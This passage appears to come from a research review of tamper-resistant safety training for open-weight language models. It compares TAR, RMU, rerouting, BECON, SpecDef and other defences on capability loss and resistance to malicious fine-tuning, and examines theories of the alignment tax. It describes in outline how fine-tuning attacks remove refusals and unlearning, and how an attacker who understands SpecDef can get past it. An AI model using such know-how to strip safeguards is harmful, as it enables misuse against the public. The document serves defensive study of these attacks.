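Rerouting therefore lost 0.01 and TAR lost 0.38. Subtracting these losses from the drops in WMDP and dividing by 0.45, the original model's margin over guessing, gives the unlearning scores:

- Rerouting: (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96
- TAR: (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45 = 0.09

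The two methods suppressed the biology knowledge about equally well, so almost all of the difference between their scores comes from capability. MT-Bench accounts for 0.33 of TAR's 0.38 loss. TAR would have scored 0.71 if MMLU had been the only measure of capability.

The score doesn't measure tamper resistance, because its WMDP figures are from before any attack. TAR would still score 0.09 even if no attacker could recover the knowledge. This affects how to read the table, because the team also used the score to choose which models to include. They saved eight versions of each model at even intervals during training, added a TAR model that TAR's developers had released, and reported the highest-scoring version for each method. They had also tuned the training settings to reach a high score by the end of training.

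The table therefore shows the version of each method with the best balance of suppression and capability, which may not be the version that best resists tampering. A version of RMU trained for longer might have resisted better but lost more capability, in which case the selection would hide a trade-off within the method. TAR's capability loss is clear despite the selection, since even its best-balanced version scored only 1.2 on MT-Bench. Che and colleagues conclude that TAR's resistance is unremarkable given how little general ability the model had left.

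### A comparison that includes refusal

Neither rerouting nor RMU teaches a model to refuse, so the table has no baseline that resembles refusal training. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* comes closer to providing one. It compares twelve methods for suppressing hazardous biology on the same Llama model, with the same number of training steps. Some teach the model to decline questions on the subject, including one that uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the model prefer a refusal to a real answer.

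After refusal training with DPO, the model solved GSM8K problems and followed instructions about as well as the original. With TAR, it did markedly worse on these written tasks than with RMU, the unlearning method TAR was built to improve on. On this evidence, TAR reduced capability substantially more than either refusal training or ordinary unlearning.

DPO preserved the model better than NPO and similar methods, which badly damaged its writing, but DPO had no clear advantage over them on MMLU.

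DPO suppressed hazardous knowledge less than the other methods did, so it isn't an equal substitute for them. On the benchmark, the original model's written answers to hazardous questions contained the correct information 70% of the time, compared with 24% after DPO, 16% after RMU and zero after TAR. DPO's protection held up best of the refusal-based methods when the model was fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, but it lost that advantage when the model was fine-tuned on hazardous text.

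The benchmark also provides evidence on whether tamper resistance itself causes the damage. Adding sharpness-aware minimization to NPO made the unlearning harder to undo, as in the earlier tests by Fan and colleagues, but NPO alone had already damaged the model. Latent adversarial training again did not make RMU consistently harder to undo.

### Refusal defences under stronger attacks

Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests after tampering. Their attacks were more persistent than those in the unlearning comparisons. For almost every pairing of model and attack, they tried dozens of configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, on which a score of 1 means full and convincing compliance.

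Their 21 models included five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all released by the developers of the defences. Each used a different defence: TAR, rerouting, latent adversarial training, the contrastive method from Simko and colleagues (CRL), or ReFAT, which simulates attacks that delete a model's internal signal for refusal.

TAR was again the only defence that gave much resistance to attacks, and the only one that greatly reduced capability. Before any attack, the unprotected model scored about 45% on MMLU-Pro and the TAR model about 18%. The most successful attack raised the TAR model's harmfulness to 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the unprotected model. After the malicious attacks, the TAR model refused an average of 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the unprotected model.

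Part of TAR's loss came from the format of its answers. In 22% of cases the model wrote out one of the options without the letter the question asked for, and the automatic grader marked these answers wrong. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the loss to this, but when a language model regraded the answers, the score rose by only 6 points, to 24%. By either figure, about 20 of the 27 lost points were for questions the model actually got wrong. Failing to give a requested letter is also a loss of ability, though a less serious one.

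The other four defences kept MMLU-Pro at 40% or above but did little to stop a malicious attacker. After tampering, the models refused between 9% and 13% of harmful requests, about the same as the unprotected model. CRL did help slightly when the fine-tuning text was harmless. Average harmfulness was then 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it, and CRL had no visible effect on MMLU-Pro. This benefit disappeared when the fine-tuning was malicious.

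The ranking of defences changed as the benchmark developed. In their February 2026 abstract, Hossain and colleagues named CRL (also called Triplet) as a leading defence. They dropped that conclusion in the later version, where they report that CRL and the unprotected model had the same average harmfulness under malicious attack, 0.85.

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mostly with the developers' recommended settings. One defence, CTRL, rewrites training data so that safe answers are easier for the model to predict. Another, T-Vaccine, carries out safety training while disturbing the model's internal processing of harmful text. Both reduced MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, below the 10% or so expected from random guessing. Even so, the average harmfulness after malicious attacks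 was at least 0.70.

Four other defences, including CRL, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the unprotected level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The retrained version of TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models.

### Tuning the defence

A defence's recommended settings may work well for the model and attacks its developer had in mind but badly for others. To test how much this mattered, Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for two defences on each of the three models. One was Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less. The other was a simplified version of TAR in which the simulated attacker takes only one step.

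The search selected the settings that left the model least harmful after a deliberately weak attack. It did not consider capability, but tuning still reduced the capability loss in five of the six cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the MMLU-Pro loss caused by Booster fell from 14 points to 8. On the Llama-3-8B base model, the loss caused by the simplified TAR fell from 13 points to 7.

Tuning generally made the models more resistant to the weak attack as well. With Booster, tuning cut harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama base model. So the recommended settings had reduced capability without improving resistance, and a developer could improve both by tuning them.

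The experiment provides less evidence about strong resistance, because harmfulness under a full-strength attack was 0.82 or higher with every version of both defences, tuned or not. Losses of 7 or 8 points are also still large. Once the wasteful settings are removed, increasing resistance further might require giving up capability, as it did when TAR's developers gave resistance more weight in their own training.

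*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* has a similar example from refusal-based unlearning. IDK+AP, which trains a model to give a fixed refusal to hazardous questions, reduced general ability much more than DPO did. When the researchers trained briefly with DPO before switching to IDK+AP, the model kept more of its ability and the unlearning remained effective, so the order of training was responsible for some of the loss.

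### Following a model through an attack

The comparisons so far look at a model before and after an attack. Two models can end in the same state even though one gave way almost immediately and the other held out nearly to the end. To capture the difference, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, test models at regular intervals while fine-tuning is under way. At each point *t* they multiply two numbers:

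- safety, which is 1 minus the model's WMDP biology score
- capability, which is its average score on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of science questions

The tamper resistance integral is the average product of a model's safety and capability scores over the whole attack. Because the scores are multiplied, a model has to be safe and capable at the same time to do well. At a given point in the attack, a model with safety of 0.9 and capability of 0.2 gets 0.18, while one with 0.6 on both gets 0.36.

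TAR had the lowest integral of the eleven models, at 0.145 in the main results and 0.161 in the accompanying discussion. Over the attack, its safety averaged 0.917 and its capability 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means the model answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, whereas a model that simply lacked the knowledge would get about 25% by guessing. Most likely, TAR often failed to give a valid answer, which would also explain its very low capability score. Much of its measured safety is therefore probably a result of the same failure.

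The results for other defences are too close to the unprotected model's to be informative. Latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and rerouting 0.297, compared with 0.316 for the unprotected model. Changing one setting of the attack moved the unprotected model's score by 0.022, which is more than either difference. The unprotected model was also Llama 3.1, whereas the defences had been applied to the slightly older Llama 3, and each test used only 100 questions.

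Phi-3-Mini and Qwen3 1.7B, small models with no special protection against tampering, took the top two places. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's carefully selected training data may explain its result. A small model can also get a high safety score just by knowing little biology, so the integral doesn't distinguish resistance to tampering from lack of knowledge. It does confirm, this time with tests at every stage of the attack, that TAR's resistance came with a collapse in capability.

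### Does greater resistance go with greater loss?

The unlearning table allows a rough estimate of whether methods that resist tampering better also lose more capability. Capability loss here is the drop in the combined measure used for the unlearning score, and resistance is how far the biology score remained below the original model's 71% after the best tampering attack. The correlation between the two is about 0.57 across all eight methods and about −0.15 without TAR. Eight methods are too few for a precise estimate, and the apparent relationship depends entirely on TAR.

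The refusal results have the same pattern. CTRL and T-Vaccine removed most of the model's measurable knowledge and still left it easy to tamper with. Booster, at its recommended settings, removed less knowledge but also left the model easy to tamper with. Rerouting, CRL, latent adversarial training and ReFAT preserved capability but gave little or no protection against a malicious attacker. A developer therefore can't infer from a large capability loss that a safeguard will resist tampering.

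These results show that losing capability doesn't reliably make a model resistant to tampering, but resistance may still require some loss. Only a model that resisted strong tampering and kept its capability would refute that, and none of these comparisons includes one. Gradient difference and CTRL lost capability without becoming resistant, and rerouting kept its capability but wasn't resistant either. The one method with substantial resistance also had one of the largest losses.

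The absence of such a model is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of the comparisons includes the most promising candidates, CIR and MCU. These more precise unlearning methods kept MMLU within about a point of the original while resisting relearning of a limited set of facts. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only defences based on refusal, not those based on ignorance. Casper and colleagues note that no benchmark has yet thoroughly compared all the main kinds of tamper-resistant training, which include pruning, meta-learning and restricted weight updates.

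Comparing methods is an indirect way to study the trade-off between tamper resistance and capability, because the methods differ in much more than resistance. It would be better to vary how strongly a single method optimizes for resistance and measure capability each time. Che and colleagues have released 64 of their models, eight for each method at different stages of training, so other researchers could examine part of the trade-off without training new models.

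### Damaged models can look safe

Damaging a model can lower its measured harmfulness, so resistance and capability loss could appear together even if neither requires the other. In the unlearning comparison that included refusal, TAR and three other methods, including NPO with sharpness-aware minimization, had a perfect score for not revealing hazardous information. But a model that produces malformed text can't state a correct answer, so it gets a perfect score even if it still has the knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* suggests that the models' poor writing may also explain why NPO and similar methods seemed resistant to jailbreaks.

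StrongREJECT has the same weakness, because it gives lower scores to harmful answers that are vague or unconvincing. Hossain and colleagues saw the effect in models with no added defence. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harmfulness of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The two refused about equally often, at 12% and 10%, but the small model's harmful answers were less specific and less persuasive. TAR's advantage in worst-case harmfulness was only slightly larger than this gap, but TAR also had a higher refusal rate, so poor writing can't be the whole explanation.

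The one-tenth limit on MMLU-Pro losses during an attack may also make a damaged model look more tamper-resistant than it is. The unprotected Llama can lose 4.5 points and stay within the limit, but the TAR model, which starts at 18%, can lose only 1.8. The researchers used 560 questions, so chance alone can move a score of 18% by one or two points. Some attacks that worked on the TAR model may therefore have been excluded.

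Model size also limits these comparisons, because every defended model had about 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and found them about as easy to tamper with as the small ones. But neither had an added defence, so the results don't show how much capability a defence would remove. There are conflicting hints from other studies. An early form of RMU did more damage to a 34-billion-parameter model than to one with 7 billion, whereas Glarou and Jaggi found that the trade-off in their pre-training method improved as models grew.

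### The missing refusal-trained control

Researchers could isolate the extra loss from tamper resistance by training two copies of a model on the same data for the same time, one with ordinary refusal training and the other with the resistant method. The main comparisons are instead between each defended model and the chat model it started from. Both had refusal training, but only the defended model had a further round of training on a narrow set of examples, which can reduce capability whatever its purpose.

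CTRL shows how misleading a comparison with the original model can be. Hossain and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with CTRL kept repeating the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt. A fresh copy fine-tuned on the same data mixture without CTRL's rewriting did the same. Without the worked examples, the CTRL model scored 8% on MMLU-Pro and the plainly trained copy scored 3%. CTRL appears to erase almost everything the model knew when compared with the original. The right control is the plainly trained copy, which lost as much capability as the CTRL model or slightly more.

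The researchers suspect that the training settings or the choice of data caused this. They had already cut the training to a tenth of the length its developers used, because the full length destroyed the model's abilities. They found that a CTRL-trained model stayed about as helpful as before on the measure CTRL's developers use, even though its MMLU-Pro score fell sharply. T-Vaccine's developers measured usefulness only after fine-tuning the model for a particular task, so their tests couldn't have shown how useful it was beforehand.

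TAR's refusal model and Booster have no similar control, so some of their losses may also come from the additional training. Latent adversarial training has the best control, because Sheshadri and colleagues released a refusal-trained model alongside their robust one. The robust model scored slightly lower on MMLU. Che and colleagues later attacked both models, together with six other safety-trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and fine-tuning broke the refusals of all eight.

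## Why resistance might cost capability

Several researchers have worked out mathematically the conditions under which a loss of capability is unavoidable. Comparing existing methods can't show this, because a better method might avoid the loss.

### A mathematical definition of the alignment tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, defines the tax using the geometry of a model's representations at one layer. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to a direction in that space, and that moving a representation along it makes the model safer. Each capability also has a direction, the one in which a small change improves that capability fastest. Safety training shifts the representations by a vector δ, whose length can't exceed a budget *B* because the training normally penalizes large changes in the model's behaviour.

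Let *v* be the safety direction and *c* a capability direction, each of length 1. The safety gain is *S* = *v* · δ, and the change in capability is *C* = *c* · δ. Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of *v* that lies in the space spanned by all the capability directions. The rate is 0 if safety is at right angles to every capability, and 1 if it lies entirely within that space. For a single capability at an angle α to safety, τ is cos²α, and the best achievable trade-off is

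*S* = *C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − *C*²)

which traces part of an ellipse. If capability must stay exactly as it was, the largest possible safety gain is *B*√(1 − τ).

Suppose *B* is 1 and cos α is −0.6, so that safety and capability partly oppose each other and τ is 0.36. The model can gain 0.8 units of safety with no change in capability. Gaining the remaining 0.2 units, to reach the full 1 unit, lowers capability by 0.6.

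The tax rate measures how closely safety and capability are tied. It is a poor measure of capability loss, however, because squaring cos α discards its sign. If cos α were +0.6, τ would still be 0.36, but the full safety gain would raise capability by 0.6. Young says that at a rate of 1 any safety gain requires a capability loss. With a single capability, the paper's formula gives that result only when the safety and capability directions are opposite. When the directions are the same, the rate is also 1, but safety and capability rise together.

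Young also divides the tax rate into two parts. The first arises because a model represents more features than its representations have dimensions, so even unrelated features overlap slightly. If *m* unrelated capabilities point in random directions in *d* dimensions, they add about *m*/*d* to the rate. A hundred such capabilities would add about 0.024 in a model with 4,096 dimensions and half that in a model with twice as many. The second part comes from overlap between the tasks themselves and doesn't shrink as models grow. Young's examples are persuasive writing, which uses many of the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry, which requires some of the same knowledge as synthesizing dangerous compounds.

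Young doesn't test the theory on a real model, but proposes measuring each task's tax rate in models of different sizes to see which rates fall. Young also shows that several earlier results fit the theory, but acknowledges that they would fit many other theories too. One of these fits is doubtful. Young attributes the large reasoning losses that Huang and colleagues found to an overlap between reasoning and safety, but Xie and colleagues used restated examples to trace most of a similar loss to the wording of the training text.

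The assumptions are also uncertain. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that safety occupies a separate linear part of a model. If the paper is right, developers may struggle to find a change that improves safety without affecting anything else. The directions can also move during training, so Sun and colleagues, whose projection method uses a similar idea in weight space, recalculate their capability directions at regular intervals. Young's results hold only for small changes to the starting model.

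A more serious limitation is that the theory describes ordinary safety training and doesn't include an attacker. An attacker can reverse a shift of δ with a shift of −δ, which has the same length whatever the angle between safety and capability. If the safeguard was at right angles to every capability, so that adding it reduced none of them, removing it won't reduce any either. A safeguard tied to useful abilities would be harder to remove without damage, and Young suggests that a model with such a safeguard should be harder to misuse. This makes the pessimistic argument about tamper resistance more precise, but the argument assumes that damage to useful abilities is the attacker's only obstacle, when a developer could also try to make the reverse shift slow to learn.

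### Condition numbers

Model immunization is an attempt to make fine-tuning a model slow on a harmful task but not on other tasks. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyse it in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* through the shape of a task's loss surface, which is the model's error on the task as a function of its weights. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of that surface changes in a given direction, and the condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, tends to be slow when this ratio is large.

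Suppose the error on a harmful task is ½(*x*² + 0.001*y*²), where *x* and *y* are the distances of two weights from their best values. The curvatures are 1 and 0.001, so their ratio, the condition number, is 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step multiplies *x* by 0.9 and *y* by 0.9999. *x* falls to 1% of its starting value in 44 steps, while *y* takes about 46,000, roughly a thousand times as many. A higher learning rate shrinks *y* faster, but above 2, each step overshoots the best value of *x* by more than the last and training fails.

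Learning a useful task that relies on the same two directions slows down just as much. But learning a useful task that relies on *x* and a third direction, also with curvature 1, still takes only 44 steps. The defender therefore wants to flatten directions that only the harmful task relies on.

Zheng and colleagues show when a defender can make a harmful task slow to learn and a useful one fast, for a linear model whose attacker trains only a final layer. The curvature of a task depends on the model's features and the task's data, and the defender can change only the features. If the harmful and useful data vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance, no choice of features can make the harmful task as slow as possible to learn and the useful one as fast as possible.

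This is a formal case of an unavoidable conflict, but it concerns how easily the model can learn something later, not what it can do now. In the linear model, the defender can change the features this way without reducing the model's present ability, as long as the change is reversible. Ordinary users would immediately notice a loss of present ability, while a loss of fine-tunability would affect only people who want to adapt the model. However, the freedom to adapt a model is a large part of the appeal of open weights.

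In an experiment on house prices, researchers treated predicting the sale price as the harmful task and predicting the plot size as the useful one. Training only to slow learning of the harmful task raised its condition number 90-fold, but also raised the useful task's 72-fold. When the researchers also trained to keep the useful task well conditioned, they avoided harming the useful task but got weaker protection. The harmful task's condition number rose only 19-fold, and the useful task's fell by about the same factor.

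They also immunized two image classifiers, using tasks such as recognizing car models as stand-ins for harmful ones. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, rose from 81.8% to 82.8% for a vision transformer but fell from 68.2% to 62.4% for ResNet18, an older kind of network. Three less effective immunization methods lowered ResNet18's accuracy by 4.4 to 4.7 points, so much of the loss may have come from the extra training rather than from resistance. The attacker again trained only the final layer, a much weaker attack than fine-tuning a whole language model.

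### A model that works normally but can't be fine-tuned

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SpecDef, that almost completely separates what a model can do now from how easily it can be fine-tuned. SpecDef relies on the fact that models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds. It greatly magnifies the effect of some weights in a few layers and adds layers that cancel the change. The outputs stay the same, but the loss curvature becomes so large that training breaks down at ordinary learning rates.

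No score on MMLU or three other general tests fell by more than a point, even when SpecDef magnified the weights a billionfold. The tests are unlikely to have missed a loss of fluency like TAR's, because SpecDef preserves the model's outputs by design and the model's prediction error on ordinary text barely changed.

The team applied SpecDef to a Llama-3.1-8B model after unlearning had removed its hazardous biology knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the biology score above 60% within 26 to 120 steps. With SpecDef at a magnification of 10,000, fine-tuning broke down at all five learning rates tested, usually within about 10 steps, and the score stayed near 20%.

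SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, because it makes training fail on any data. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later work could limit the effect to particular kinds of data, but the result for linear models implies that this will be difficult when harmful and harmless data rely on the same directions.

The protection also depends on the attacker not understanding the defence. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who does understand it can restore normal training by making the model larger, and that this applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. In their test on a small model, the attacker needed roughly 4 to 10 times as many parameters, depending on the strength of the defence. SpecDef therefore shows that a model can resist ordinary fine-tuning without losing current ability, but not that it can resist an attacker who understands the defence without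 such a loss.

### What condition numbers miss

A large condition number doesn't guarantee slow learning, even in the two-weight example. If *x* and *y* both start at 10, the error is 50.05, and nearly all of it comes from *x*. After 44 steps, the error has fallen by 99.9% although *y* has hardly moved, so an attacker wouldn't need to wait for *y*.

The earlier theory limits how slow training can be in the worst case, but actual progress can be much faster. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) identifies this gap and proves that harmful error stays high when the condition number is large and the slope of the error surface remains small throughout the attack. A defender should therefore put the model on a plateau, where harmful error is high but the surface is nearly flat. The proof assumes that the surface curves upwards in every direction and that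 the attacker uses all the data at every step, neither of which is true of ordinary language-model training.

The BECON method adds two things to refusal training. It penalizes the model if one small step of harmful training would noticeably reduce its error on harmful data. For small steps, this penalizes the steepness of that error, much as sharpness-aware unlearning does. BECON also increases an estimate of the condition number rather than the exact value, which would take too much computation for a large model.

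Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on data that was one-fifth harmful examples and four-fifths GSM8K problems. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of test requests if it had received only refusal training, 20.1% with the condition-number part, 10.4% with the plateau part and 3.7% with both. When the harmless data came from a news classification task instead, the condition-number part alone reduced harmful answers from 34.6% to 13.6%, and adding the plateau part made no further difference.

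The team also combined BECON with NPO, an unlearning method, to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. After three passes of relearning, the WMDP biology score rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone but stayed at 26% with BECON added. After relearning on 60 samples, it reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON added. This is strong resistance to a small attack. However, Nguyen and colleagues report no general scores for the unlearned models, and an earlier study found that NPO alone badly reduced the same model's MMLU score. The biology results are therefore weak evidence about whether BECON reduces capability further.

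### Measuring harmless fine-tuning

The team measured capability for the version of BECON that protects refusal. The first four rows below show scores before any fine-tuning, and the last three show scores after harmless fine-tuning on the task being tested.

| Test | Base Llama-2-7B | With BECON |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| ARC-easy | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag | 59.0% | 55.3% |
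| Film review sentiment, after fine-tuning | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| News classification, after fine-tuning | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning | 18.2% | 16.0% |

BECON clearly reduced the model's current ability on ARC-easy and HellaSwag, but the model could still learn all three harmless tasks. The loss on GSM8K disappears with a better baseline. After the same harmless fine-tuning, a copy with ordinary refusal training scored only 12.2% on that task, lower than the BECON model. Refusal training may also explain some of the losses on ARC-easy and HellaSwag, but the table has no refusal-trained model to check this against.

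BECON's protection weakened as the attacker trained for longer. When the attacker used only harmful data, the model gave harmful answers 1% of the time after five passes through the data, 27% after 20 and 53% after 100. By then it was about as harmful as models protected with TAR or RepNoise. BECON shows that a developer can slow small attacks while preserving the model's ability to learn from harmless fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that a developer can do both against large attacks. TAR's biology model could also still learn a harmless subject, economics, but it had lost far more of its existing ability.

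### Narrow facts, shared science and willingness to comply

Under both the geometric and condition-number accounts, protecting a narrow fact should take away little capability, because few other tasks need the directions that encode it. Consistent with this, the CIR and MCU models resisted relearning with little loss of capability. MCU also fits the condition-number account closely. In a roughly linear model, the minor components that MCU changes are directions of low curvature, so an attacker's training reverses the changes slowly, just as it moves *y* slowly in the example.

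Filtering probably creates resistance in a different way. The number of training steps depends on how far the weights have to move as well as on curvature, and they should have to move further in a model that never learned the subject. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned many protected models on hazardous biology at the same learning rate, most of the unlearned Llama models passed 60% within about 70 steps, whereas a filtered Deep Ignorance model had reached only 48% after 510. At three times that learning rate, the filtered model needed 126 steps. It also had a different base model, so the gap isn't all due to filtering. Still, this kind of resistance doesn't require the developer to alter directions that other abilities use.

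Both accounts predict that a model will lose useful capability when hazardous knowledge overlaps with ordinary science, because a developer can't remove a shared fact, or make it slow to relearn, for attackers alone. Measurements partly support this prediction. Unlearning and TAR both damaged harmless biology knowledge, but token-level filtering reduced this kind of loss, so some of it comes from imprecise methods. The prediction applies only to safeguards that remove knowledge, since a model can refuse a question and still know the answer.

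For a general disposition, such as willingness to comply, the predicted loss is different for present ability than for the ability to learn. Refusal seems to take up few directions, so adding it should reduce present ability very little, and careful refusal training does cause only small losses. Making refusal hard to remove should slow learning more broadly, because learning to answer harmful requests is much like learning to answer any request. TAR's refusal results fit this prediction, since the model lost capability and fine-tuning still broke most of its protection.

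BECON appears to be a counterexample to the prediction, at least for small attacks, because its model resisted harmful fine-tuning and still learned harmless tasks. But two of those tasks required only a one- or two-word label, and the third was school mathematics. None closely resembles learning to give helpful answers to a wide range of requests. A much more direct test would be to fine-tune the protected model and a refusal-trained copy on ordinary instructions and compare their progress.
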